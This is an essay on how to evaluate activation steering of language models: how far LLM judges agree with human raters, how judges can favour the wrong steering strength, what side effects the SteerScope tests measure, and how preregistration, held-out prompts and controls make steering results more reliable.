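Xenos and colleagues ran a larger study with a different judge, Qwen2.5-32B. They took 296 texts covering ten concepts and five methods, including no steering, and had 23 people rate them without knowing which method had produced which text. To copy the judge's limited information, they showed each text on three successive screens:

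1. The rater saw only the text and rated its fluency.
2. The instruction appeared, and the rater judged whether the text was related to it.
3. The concept appeared, and the rater judged how fully the text included it.

Raters couldn't go back to change an earlier answer, and none of them saw two responses to the same instruction. Each rater first had to pass two checks, one of which was to give a 0 for fluency to a text that repeated one sentence three times. Before the study began, the team had set the rule for excluding raters who failed.

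| Rating | Correlation between people and judge | Exact agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

The human raters and the automated judge ranked the five methods in the same order, but the size of the winner's lead differed. The team's own method came first with an overall score of 1.01 in both sets of ratings, while the runner-up scored 0.50 in one and 0.66 in the other.

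People gave 77% of the texts full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 175 of the 296 texts a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to this difference in strictness, since ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison provides little evidence on whether the judge recognises oversteering. All the steered texts came from strengths that the judge had already scored highly, so probably few of them were badly broken. A judge that is stricter than people about fluency will tend to choose a lower strength than they would.

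The agreement on concepts partly reflects the instructions people received. Xenos and colleagues told raters not to mark a text down because the concept didn't suit the request. They report that without this instruction, people penalised the out-of-place mentions that steering is designed to produce. The study therefore shows that the judge agrees fairly well with people who follow rules like its own. An ordinary user who asks about dog training and gets an answer that keeps mentioning islands may rate it lower than these raters would.

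The study also left out concepts from code and mathematics, which make up about a third of AxBench, and concepts such as punctuation marks, where successful steering looks the same as damaged text. The judge's ratings of all these concepts remain unchecked.

### What a correlation near 0.6 allows

If ratings follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of r will put a random pair of texts in the same order with probability

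1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.58, the formula gives 70%. It is only approximate for a three-point scale, but it shows why the judge can match people on more than 90% of easy pairs and still be unreliable on ordinary ones. A second human reader, with r = 0.57, would agree with the first 69% of the time. Replacing one reader with a judge therefore loses little accuracy on each text, and the judge can read far more texts.

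Averaging the judge's ratings over many texts makes them much more useful. Suppose its rating of one text typically differs by 0.6 from the average rating of many readers, and these errors are random. Its average over 5 texts will typically be off by 0.27, and its average over 500 texts by 0.03. So a judge can rank methods well even though its rating of a single text is unreliable.

If a judge's errors depend on the steering strength, rating more texts won't average them out. Suppose readers would rate texts 1.00 on average at strength 4 and 0.90 at strength 6. The judge overrates blunt mentions of the concept, which are more common at strength 6, so its long-run averages are 1.05 and 1.15. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the judge will rate the worse strength higher about 60% of the time with 5 texts at each strength, and more than 99% of the time with 500.

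The published human checks don't rule out such an error. Xenos and colleagues had people compare methods, each at the settings already chosen for it, but not several strengths of the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* did check the order of its strengths, by having its judge compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and converting the wins and losses into Elo ratings. The same judge also gave the 0-to-100 scores, so the check can show that the order doesn't depend on that scale, but not that people would agree with it.

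### How a judge can favour the wrong strength

The most obvious risk is that the judge rewards an answer for merely mentioning the concept. AxBench doesn't show its concept judge the user's request and tells it to ignore coherence, so the judge can't tell whether the mention belongs in the answer. The relevance and fluency ratings should catch the worst cases, but they don't catch everything, because the relevance judge checks only whether the answer is on topic, not whether it is useful.

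A judge can also accept strange phrasing that its instructions never mention. Yang and Jia's judge, for example, counted possessives such as "'s friend" as retractions. A judge can also make the opposite error and penalise phrasing that suits the trait. Izawa and colleagues noticed that texts with low coherence scores often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. The capitals may just accompany confused writing, but if the judge lowers scores because of the capitals themselves, it will favour too low a strength for a trait that people naturally express in capitals.

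Language models may also prefer text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLM evaluators recognise and favour their own output. This is a concern for AxBench, where GPT-4o-mini rated the results. It had also written the examples that several methods learned from and the instructions for the prompting baseline, but the SAE features used neither.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* provides a useful check, because it had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the examples and instructions and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, prompting raised the overall score by 1.03 over unsteered text on 50 concepts. ReFT-r1 raised it by 0.58, difference of means by 0.35 and SAE features by 0.08. These four methods came in the same order as in AxBench, so the judge's preference for its own writing probably doesn't explain AxBench's ranking of them. (A-PSR, which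 AxBench didn't test, beat prompting with a gain of 1.18.)

Choosing the strength with the highest judge score is also likely to select one that the judge overrates, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy averages is usually too high. Testing on held-out prompts removes the error due to chance, but not the error due to the judge's consistent preferences, because the same judge scores both sets of prompts. AxBench and Xenos et al. both used the same judge to choose strengths and to measure the final results.

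### Checking the judge

A second judge, preferably from another developer, can score the held-out texts after the first judge's scores have been used to choose the strength. If the steered texts lose much of their advantage over unsteered ones with the second judge, the chosen strength probably reflects the first judge's biases. Two judges can still miss the same faults, particularly if they use the same prompt. For example, replacing GPT-4o-mini with another model won't reveal invented facts if neither is instructed to check for them.

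Measures that don't use a judge can help, though some are weak. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also measures the probability of each steered text under the unsteered model. Izawa and colleagues computed perplexity in much the same way and found that it didn't predict the loss of coherence.

Blind ratings by people are better evidence and needn't take long. The 23 raters in Xenos and colleagues' study each took about half an hour, or less than two minutes per text. At that rate, one person could rate 20 texts at each of three strengths in under two hours. The texts should be randomly sampled and shuffled, and the strength should be hidden because a reader who knows which texts come from the favoured setting may look for signs of success.

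The sample should also include unsteered texts, which show how often the concept turns up anyway. In Xenos and colleagues' tests, unsteered text had an average AxBench score of 0.15 to 0.17, depending on the model, about the same as the 0.165 for SAE features in AxBench. The figures aren't directly comparable because the judges and concepts differed, but they show that a low score can mislead without a baseline. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* subtracts the unsteered score and finds that SAE features added 0.07 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.08 in the larger one, a small but probably real gain.

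Texts steered with a meaningless vector are a stricter control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* made such vectors by shuffling the labels on the examples before subtracting the averages. It then chose their strength from the same 14 options and by the same rule as for real difference-of-means vectors, which few other studies have done. The meaningless vectors changed the overall score by −0.01 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. One published method, Spherical Steering, gained 0.02 in the larger model, so there is no reason to think it had any effect there. These figures come from choosing one strength for all 500 concepts. Chance would affect the scores much more if a separate strength were chosen for each concept from a few texts.

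### Damage that the ratings don't cover

Even a perfect judge of concept, relevance and fluency would miss much of what steering does to a model. A vector that makes answers more cheerful might also make the model worse at arithmetic, and nobody would notice this by reading its answers about holidays. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests for such effects. Its test suite, SteerScope, applies 23 methods to two Gemma models and measures eleven kinds of damage.

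| What might get worse | Test | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and fluency (two measures) | AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini rates the text |
| General knowledge | MMLU | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Mathematics | MATH | Exact answer |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | A program checks the text |
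| Resistance to common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Social bias (two measures) | BBQ | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Refusing harmful requests | JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1 8B judges the reply |
| Answering harmless requests | JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1 8B judges the reply |

For each test, the damage at a given strength is

damage = (unsteered score − steered score) / (range of the scale)

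with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven results. A composite of 0.10 means that the model lost, on average, a tenth of the scale on each test.

Most of the adjustable methods ran at 14 strengths, and damage generally grew with the concept rating. At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 in the smaller model, with composite damage of 0.11, and by 1.30 in the larger one, with composite damage of 0.12.

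Relevance and fluency account for little of this damage, so someone who chose the strength by an AxBench-style judge's overall score would have missed most of it. The paper gives separate figures for 50 concepts, where A-PSR lowered relevance in the larger model by 10% of the scale and fluency by 5%. If the same holds for all the concepts, about nine-tenths of the total damage came from the nine tests that the judge doesn't cover. In the smaller model, the share was about three-quarters.

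The composite weights all eleven tests equally, which few users would do. To see how much this matters, the team drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no competing setting beat prompting on both the concept rating and the damage. That share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one when the weights fell mostly on a few tests. Someone who needs a stronger effect may still choose A-PSR and accept the damage, since in the smaller model it raised the concept rating by 1.31 on the 50 concepts, against 0.96 for prompting.

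Results on individual tests can differ from the average. At low strengths, steering sometimes improved a score, and when the team reversed the vectors that had raised MMLU, the gains disappeared or became losses. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the concept, not just on disturbing the model slightly. In the larger model, a method's rank on refusing harmless requests had a weak or negative relationship with its rank on most other tests. A developer who cares about unnecessary refusals has to test for them separately.

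SteerScope also has gaps. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of concepts but not for judges' errors, and the slower tests used only 50 concepts. Five of its eleven measures use only the probabilities of answer options, so they may miss damage to longer answers. In Izawa and colleagues' tests, the judge detected such damage while MMLU scores stayed stable, because a model can still pick the right option at strengths that severely degrade its longer answers.

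## What does preregistration add?

A held-out set keeps researchers from tuning the strength to the prompts they report on, but they can still decide, after seeing the results, what those results were supposed to show. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers write down the hypothesis, the settings and the pass mark, and store the dated document, before they see the test data.

Suppose a researcher picks a strength for a calm vector on one set of prompts and then tests it on 50 new ones. Without steering, the texts average 0.85 for calm on a scale from 0 to 2. With steering, ten texts loop and score 0, while the other 40 average 1.0. If the researcher counts all 50, steering lowered the average by 0.05. If they drop the looping texts as invalid, it raised the average by 0.15. They could also switch to a different rating, or report that the texts became more polite. All these results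 would come from held-out prompts, but the researcher could still choose among them after seeing them. A preregistered plan removes that choice by fixing the hypothesis, the score and the exclusions in advance.

The choice of score alone can make a failure look like a success. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts could be right nearly 100% of the time, because so few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first.

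Preregistration also fixes the significance threshold. If Luo and colleagues hadn't set theirs at 0.01 in advance, they could have used the customary 0.05 and called their p-value of 0.016 a success.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s to help recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a policy that experimenters should state their hypotheses and methods before starting.

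Psychologists took up preregistration after their field's reproducibility crisis of the early 2010s. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis they had formed after seeing the results as if they had held it all along.

In machine learning, unlike in most of psychology, researchers often can't register the best settings in advance because they have to try some first to find them. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the range of settings and the method for choosing among them. A plan for a steering study can therefore state the rule for selecting a strength without fixing the strength.

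Hofman and colleagues handle the same difficulty by splitting the plan in two. Before training anything, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. After tuning, but before touching the test data, they record the final model and its settings, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already looked at the test data. A steering study could likewise record its plan before the strength sweep, then record the chosen strength before running the held-out prompts.

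The team tried the protocol on six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite plan. One registered a way of filling in missing answers and kept to it even after deciding that another way was better. The team then asked the students what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for instance by changing the settings and testing again, even though they had just used a protocol designed to prevent this. Six people's answers to a hypothetical question can't show how common this is.

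### Six predictions about a minus sign

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar fixed their plans in unusual detail before running the steering experiment in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (November 2026). Language models working through a long calculation sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong but do everything else correctly. The team looked for the layers that produce the sign and tested whether steering there would change it.

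The researchers used five open models and two tasks: calculating the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers and integrating by parts. They divided 3,253 solutions, some right and some wrong, into a discovery batch of 1,000 and a held-out batch of 2,253. They used the discovery batch to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks.

The recipe for the direction needs no example texts. From the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, the team took the entries for "−", subtracted those for "+", adjusted for the model's last normalisation step and rescaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction d, they steered with

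h ← h − α(h · d)d

where h · d measures how far the activation points towards minus. At α = 1 the step removes that part of the activation exactly. At α = 3 it leaves a part twice as large pointing towards plus.

They fixed three strengths (α = 1, 2 and 3), two layers per model, and a single position, just before the model writes the sign. They judged the flips at α = 3 rather than at each model's best strength.

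The team wrote one plan per model and a second one for Llama's integrals. They froze them between 31 August and 15 September 2026 in git commits, which are dated snapshots of a set of files. Each commit also contained the held-out cases and the list of layers to test. The plans made six predictions, in outline:

1. The model settles on the wrong sign in its last layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
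3. The direction separates cases where the model writes minus from cases where it writes plus.
4. Removing the direction, or the output of the chosen layers, weakens the wrong sign.
5. The same signal affects correct answers in a stated way.
6. Steering flips signs, while a random direction of the same size does nothing.

The details differed between models; for Phi-4, the team predicted that steering would fail. The table shows how many pass marks each model met and the result for the sixth prediction on held-out determinants.

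| Model | Met | Not met | Share of signs that had to flip | Signs flipped at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | none | no minimum | 71 of 163 (44%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 1 miss | no minimum | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 near-misses | at least 5% | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 near-miss | at least 20% | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | none | at most 10% | 6 of 145 (4%) |

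The total is 23 of 29. Gemma has only five scored predictions because the team withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything. The 23 include Llama's steering test, which the team added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 of 28. (On the separate plan for Llama's integrals, the team met 11 of 12 marks.)

Qwen's miss was on the third prediction, where the minus and plus cases were in the reverse of the predicted order at the two frozen layers. The predicted order appeared only at a later layer. Mistral's near-miss was on timing, with 56% of its integral errors peaking late enough against a threshold of 60%. Gemma fell short on the first four predictions. For example, only 43% of its determinant errors and 40% of its integral errors peaked late enough, against a threshold of 50%. Its result on the third prediction was also reversed at the main layers,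 as with Qwen, so "near-miss" seems generous for that result.

The number of marks met is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because some marks were much easier to meet than others. Llama and Qwen passed the steering test if the average score of the written sign fell, and fell further at each strength, while the control stayed flat, even if no sign flipped. The team had also seen the discovery results when it set the marks, so a pass mainly shows that a pattern held up on new problems of the same kind. That is still worth knowing, and the random direction supports it well, since it produced only one flip in 923 cases.

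The Phi result depends on the registered strengths. In exploratory tests on the discovery batch, steering single layers at α = 12 flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integral errors. The test of the frozen prediction therefore shows only that Phi resists steering at strengths of 1 to 3.

Meeting the sixth mark also doesn't make the direction a useful repair. At α = 3, steering Llama broke 131 of the 138 correct determinant solutions in which a minus sign was right. The team discovered that the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake" because they ran the same test on correct answers.

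Agarwal and colleagues give two different accounts of which layers they froze for Gemma. In one appendix, they write that they froze layers 55 and 58, and that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. In another, they write that they had frozen 58 and 60. Both appendices report 18 flips on held-out determinants, so they probably describe the same run. If the held-out data influenced the choice of layers, Gemma's steering result isn't a clean held-out result. The team published the plans with their commit history, so readers can check.

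### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

A psychologist who registers a plan in May can't have analysed people who take part in June. Someone with a language model can run the held-out prompts in minutes, look at the results and then write the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way round this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, published in June 2026. (P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.) Their protocol has four steps:

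1. Finalise the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with exact rules for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the analysis on that model and report the result.

Only a model's developer can tune a prompt to it before its release. The protocol also relies on prompts tuned to one model often failing on the next. The team tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and should have picked the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 set-ups, with different prompts and sampling settings, on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model judged at least 3% of the reviews to be AI-written,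 or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

On the next model, 17 of the 23 false effects for the reviews (74%) and 32 of the 44 for the diaries (73%) disappeared. The team also registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one produced one again. In a separate test on the diaries, real effects survived the change of model about as often as they survived a second measurement on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

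Thomas and colleagues don't compare these numbers with how often set-ups crossed the 53% line overall. In their published diary results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and set-up did so, or 24%. Among set-ups that had crossed it on one model, 27% crossed it again on the next. A set-up that had worked before was therefore hardly more likely to work again than any other, so waiting for a new model makes tuning useless. The protocol relies on this. But the line is so low that a researcher who follows the protocol faithfully would still get a false effect about a quarter of the time. False effects become rare only with a stricter pass mark. Only 2 of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the level that the team gives for significance at 5%.

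### Can steering wait for the next model?

A researcher can preregister the procedure for choosing a steering vector and its strength, as Bell and Kampman suggest for tuning in general. Registering "α = 4 at layer 15" for a new model would be pointless, because a vector and its strength are specific to one model. The plan would name the texts for building the vector, a rule for choosing the layer, the candidate strengths as fractions of the activation norm, and a rule for picking one of them on a selection set. It could cover only models whose activations researchers can change, which rules out most commercial models for outsiders.

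A new model is a better test than fresh prompts of whether a steering method works in general. But if the procedure fails on the new model, the original vector may still work well in the old one, so fresh prompts are the right test for a claim about one model. Agarwal and colleagues came fairly close to testing on new models by applying one recipe to five models in sequence, though all five already existed.

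Thomas and colleagues studied prompts and sampling settings, so their transfer rates may not apply to steering. A steering procedure that chooses a new strength for each model might transfer better than a fixed prompt.

### Why deviations have to be listed

Researchers rarely follow a plan exactly, and *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much a departure can matter. The paper tests whether language models leave out medical information that people need. Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF, a public registry, and ran 60 scenarios on six models. An AI evaluator scored the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. The first hypothesis was that every model's median score would be above 0.5.

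All six models passed in the main analysis, where GPT-5.2 had the largest p-value, about 0.00003. But 18 of GPT-5.2's 125 scored responses were empty, and the main analysis gave each of these the worst score. The preregistered plan excluded empty responses. It also called for one figure per scenario, while the main analysis counted repeated responses separately. Five of the six models passed in the preregistered analysis, and GPT-5.2 failed with a p-value of 0.08.

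The empty responses reversed another result. Gringras compared how much models left out when a patient asked and when a doctor asked about the same case. GPT-5.2 appeared to withhold more from doctors when the empty responses were included (a gap of −0.52), but more from patients when they were excluded (+0.41). Nearly all the empty responses came from the doctors' version. A steering study must also decide whether to include texts that loop or break off.

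Gringras made other changes to the plan. About two-thirds of the scores in the main analysis came from a pilot, although the plan had ruled out pilot data. The models also received a general instruction that the plan didn't include. Because the paper discloses these changes and gives both versions of the first result, readers can decide which version to trust. Registration also lets readers see that one prediction failed. Gringras had expected the gap between patients and doctors to grow with the amount of safety training, but found no support for this.

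### Proving when the plan was written

A plan is convincing only if other people can tell that it was written before the experiment. The simplest tool for this is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone edits the file. A researcher can publish the hash before the experiment and the plan afterwards, which keeps the idea private until then. The hash has to be published because one kept only on the researcher's own computer doesn't show when the plan was written.

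Hofman and colleagues suggest committing the plan to a code repository, which takes almost no extra work for people who already use one. But the date on a commit comes from the researcher's computer, and the researcher can change it or rewrite the history. Pushing the commit to a public site before the experiment, as Agarwal and colleagues report doing, makes this harder because other people can keep copies.

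Third-party registries such as OSF and AsPredicted date the plan themselves. They also make it harder to register many plans and show only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after a set period. A registry is therefore the better choice for a published study, while for internal work a public commit is a reasonable substitute. Neither proves that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment in private.

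### Labels for results

Most papers mix planned tests with findings the researchers noticed along the way, so each result needs a label. Three labels are enough for most steering studies: "pilot" for anything that helped shape the plan, "preregistered" for tests that followed it, and "exploratory" for everything else. An exploratory result can be the most interesting one in the paper, but it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

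Shalev Merin (2026) also labels verdicts in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of whether language models work out intermediate results before writing an answer. One test replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another problem and checks whether the answer changes. The part counts as "used" if this changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random replacement does, with a confidence interval above zero. It counts as "not used" if the top of the interval is below 2 points. Results in between are "unclear", and a test that fails its own checks is "unscorable". With these categories, a researcher doesn't have to call a weak result a yes or a no.

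The study also shows how to replace a registered test that turns out to be bad. One of the tests failed on a case where the right answer was known. Shalev Merin looked for the cause in an analysis marked as exploratory, designed a new test, froze it, and judged it only on cases that hadn't been used to design it. One of those cases was unusable because the model's accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%. Shalev Merin swapped in another model after seeing this, and disclosed the swap.

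### Objections

Søgaard and colleagues set out the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first worries that it will stifle exploration, because researchers who study what a model can do often find things they couldn't have predicted. Zeny replies that exploratory work doesn't need a plan, and that researchers whose hypothesis fails should be free to relabel their work as exploratory. Socart answers that if registered work earns more respect, supervisors will push students towards safe, predictable projects. This is a real risk, but it comes from how people reward research. In a steering study, researchers can still read outputs for a week before writing a plan.

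Plans can also be too vague to constrain anyone. Several of the doctoral students in the Hofman study first listed options they might try rather than decisions. A precise plan can still leave room for choice. Gringras registered two standards for scenarios in which caution was the right response, and the omission score met one and missed the other. The remedy is to write the plan so that a stranger could apply it and reach the same verdict, and for steering, much of the plan can be written as a program.

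Another objection is that people can look at the data first and then register whichever hypothesis did well. Zeny answers that researchers should register before collecting data, but Socart points out that language researchers mostly reuse existing datasets. Steering researchers can follow Zeny's advice more easily because they can quickly write new prompts. Preregistration still offers little protection against someone determined to cheat, but it does more to help researchers who would honestly forget what they had expected.

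Socart also argues that going on record hardens people's commitment to an idea, so they may defend a method against the evidence once they have announced that it works. Zeny does not reply to this directly in the dialogue. A numerical pass mark helps because people find it hard to argue with a number they chose themselves. Stating in advance what would count as failure also helps. The sign-error team kept Qwen's miss on the scorecard even though the expected pattern appeared at a later layer.

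Søgaard and colleagues conclude that language research should require preregistration only where mistakes could do serious harm, since most errors in the field do little damage and other researchers soon correct them. But they assume that reviewers must approve each plan before work begins. A dated one-page plan takes far less effort, so their argument applies less strongly to it.

### A sample registration

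The plan below is for an invented study of whether a vector makes an 8-billion-parameter model write more calmly. All ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adding the vector makes answers to ordinary requests calmer without making them much less fluent. |
| Pilot | Read outputs for 20 prompts at any strength. Use them to set the range below, then discard them. |
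| Vector | Difference of means from 200 calm and 200 agitated texts, added at layer 16 to every generated token. |
| Candidate strengths | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the average activation norm. |
| Selection rule | On 40 new prompts, take the strength with the highest calm rating among those with an average fluency of at least 1.5. If two tie, take the lower. If none qualifies, take 5%. |
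| Held-out prompts | 200 prompts from the same source, with one steered and one unsteered text for each. Run them once, after recording the chosen strength in a dated second entry. |
| Exclusions | None. Empty and looping texts get 0 on both ratings. |
| Judge | One named model and version, with the full prompts attached. Two people also rate 60 random texts without knowing which are steered. |
| Control | 19 random vectors. Choose a strength for each by the same rule, then run the same held-out prompts. |
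| Pass | The 95% interval for the rise in the calm rating lies wholly above 0.2, the rise is larger than with any random vector, and fluency falls by no more than 0.2. |
| Fail | The interval lies wholly below 0.2, or a random vector does as well, or fluency falls by more than 0.2. Any other result is unclear. |
| Examples | Print both texts for five held-out prompts, drawn with the random seed 2026. Label any other example as hand-picked. |
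| Deviations | List every change with its date and reason, and report the result of the original analysis beside the new one. |

The human ratings are a check on the judge and don't affect the verdict. If the real vector beats all 19 random ones, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the difference between paired texts has a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the average, so the measured rise would have to be above about 0.31 to pass. The plan uses 5,600 texts to choose strengths for the 20 vectors and 4,200 for the final test. A program can generate and score all of them, and apart from the pilot, people only have to read the 60 texts for the blind ratings.
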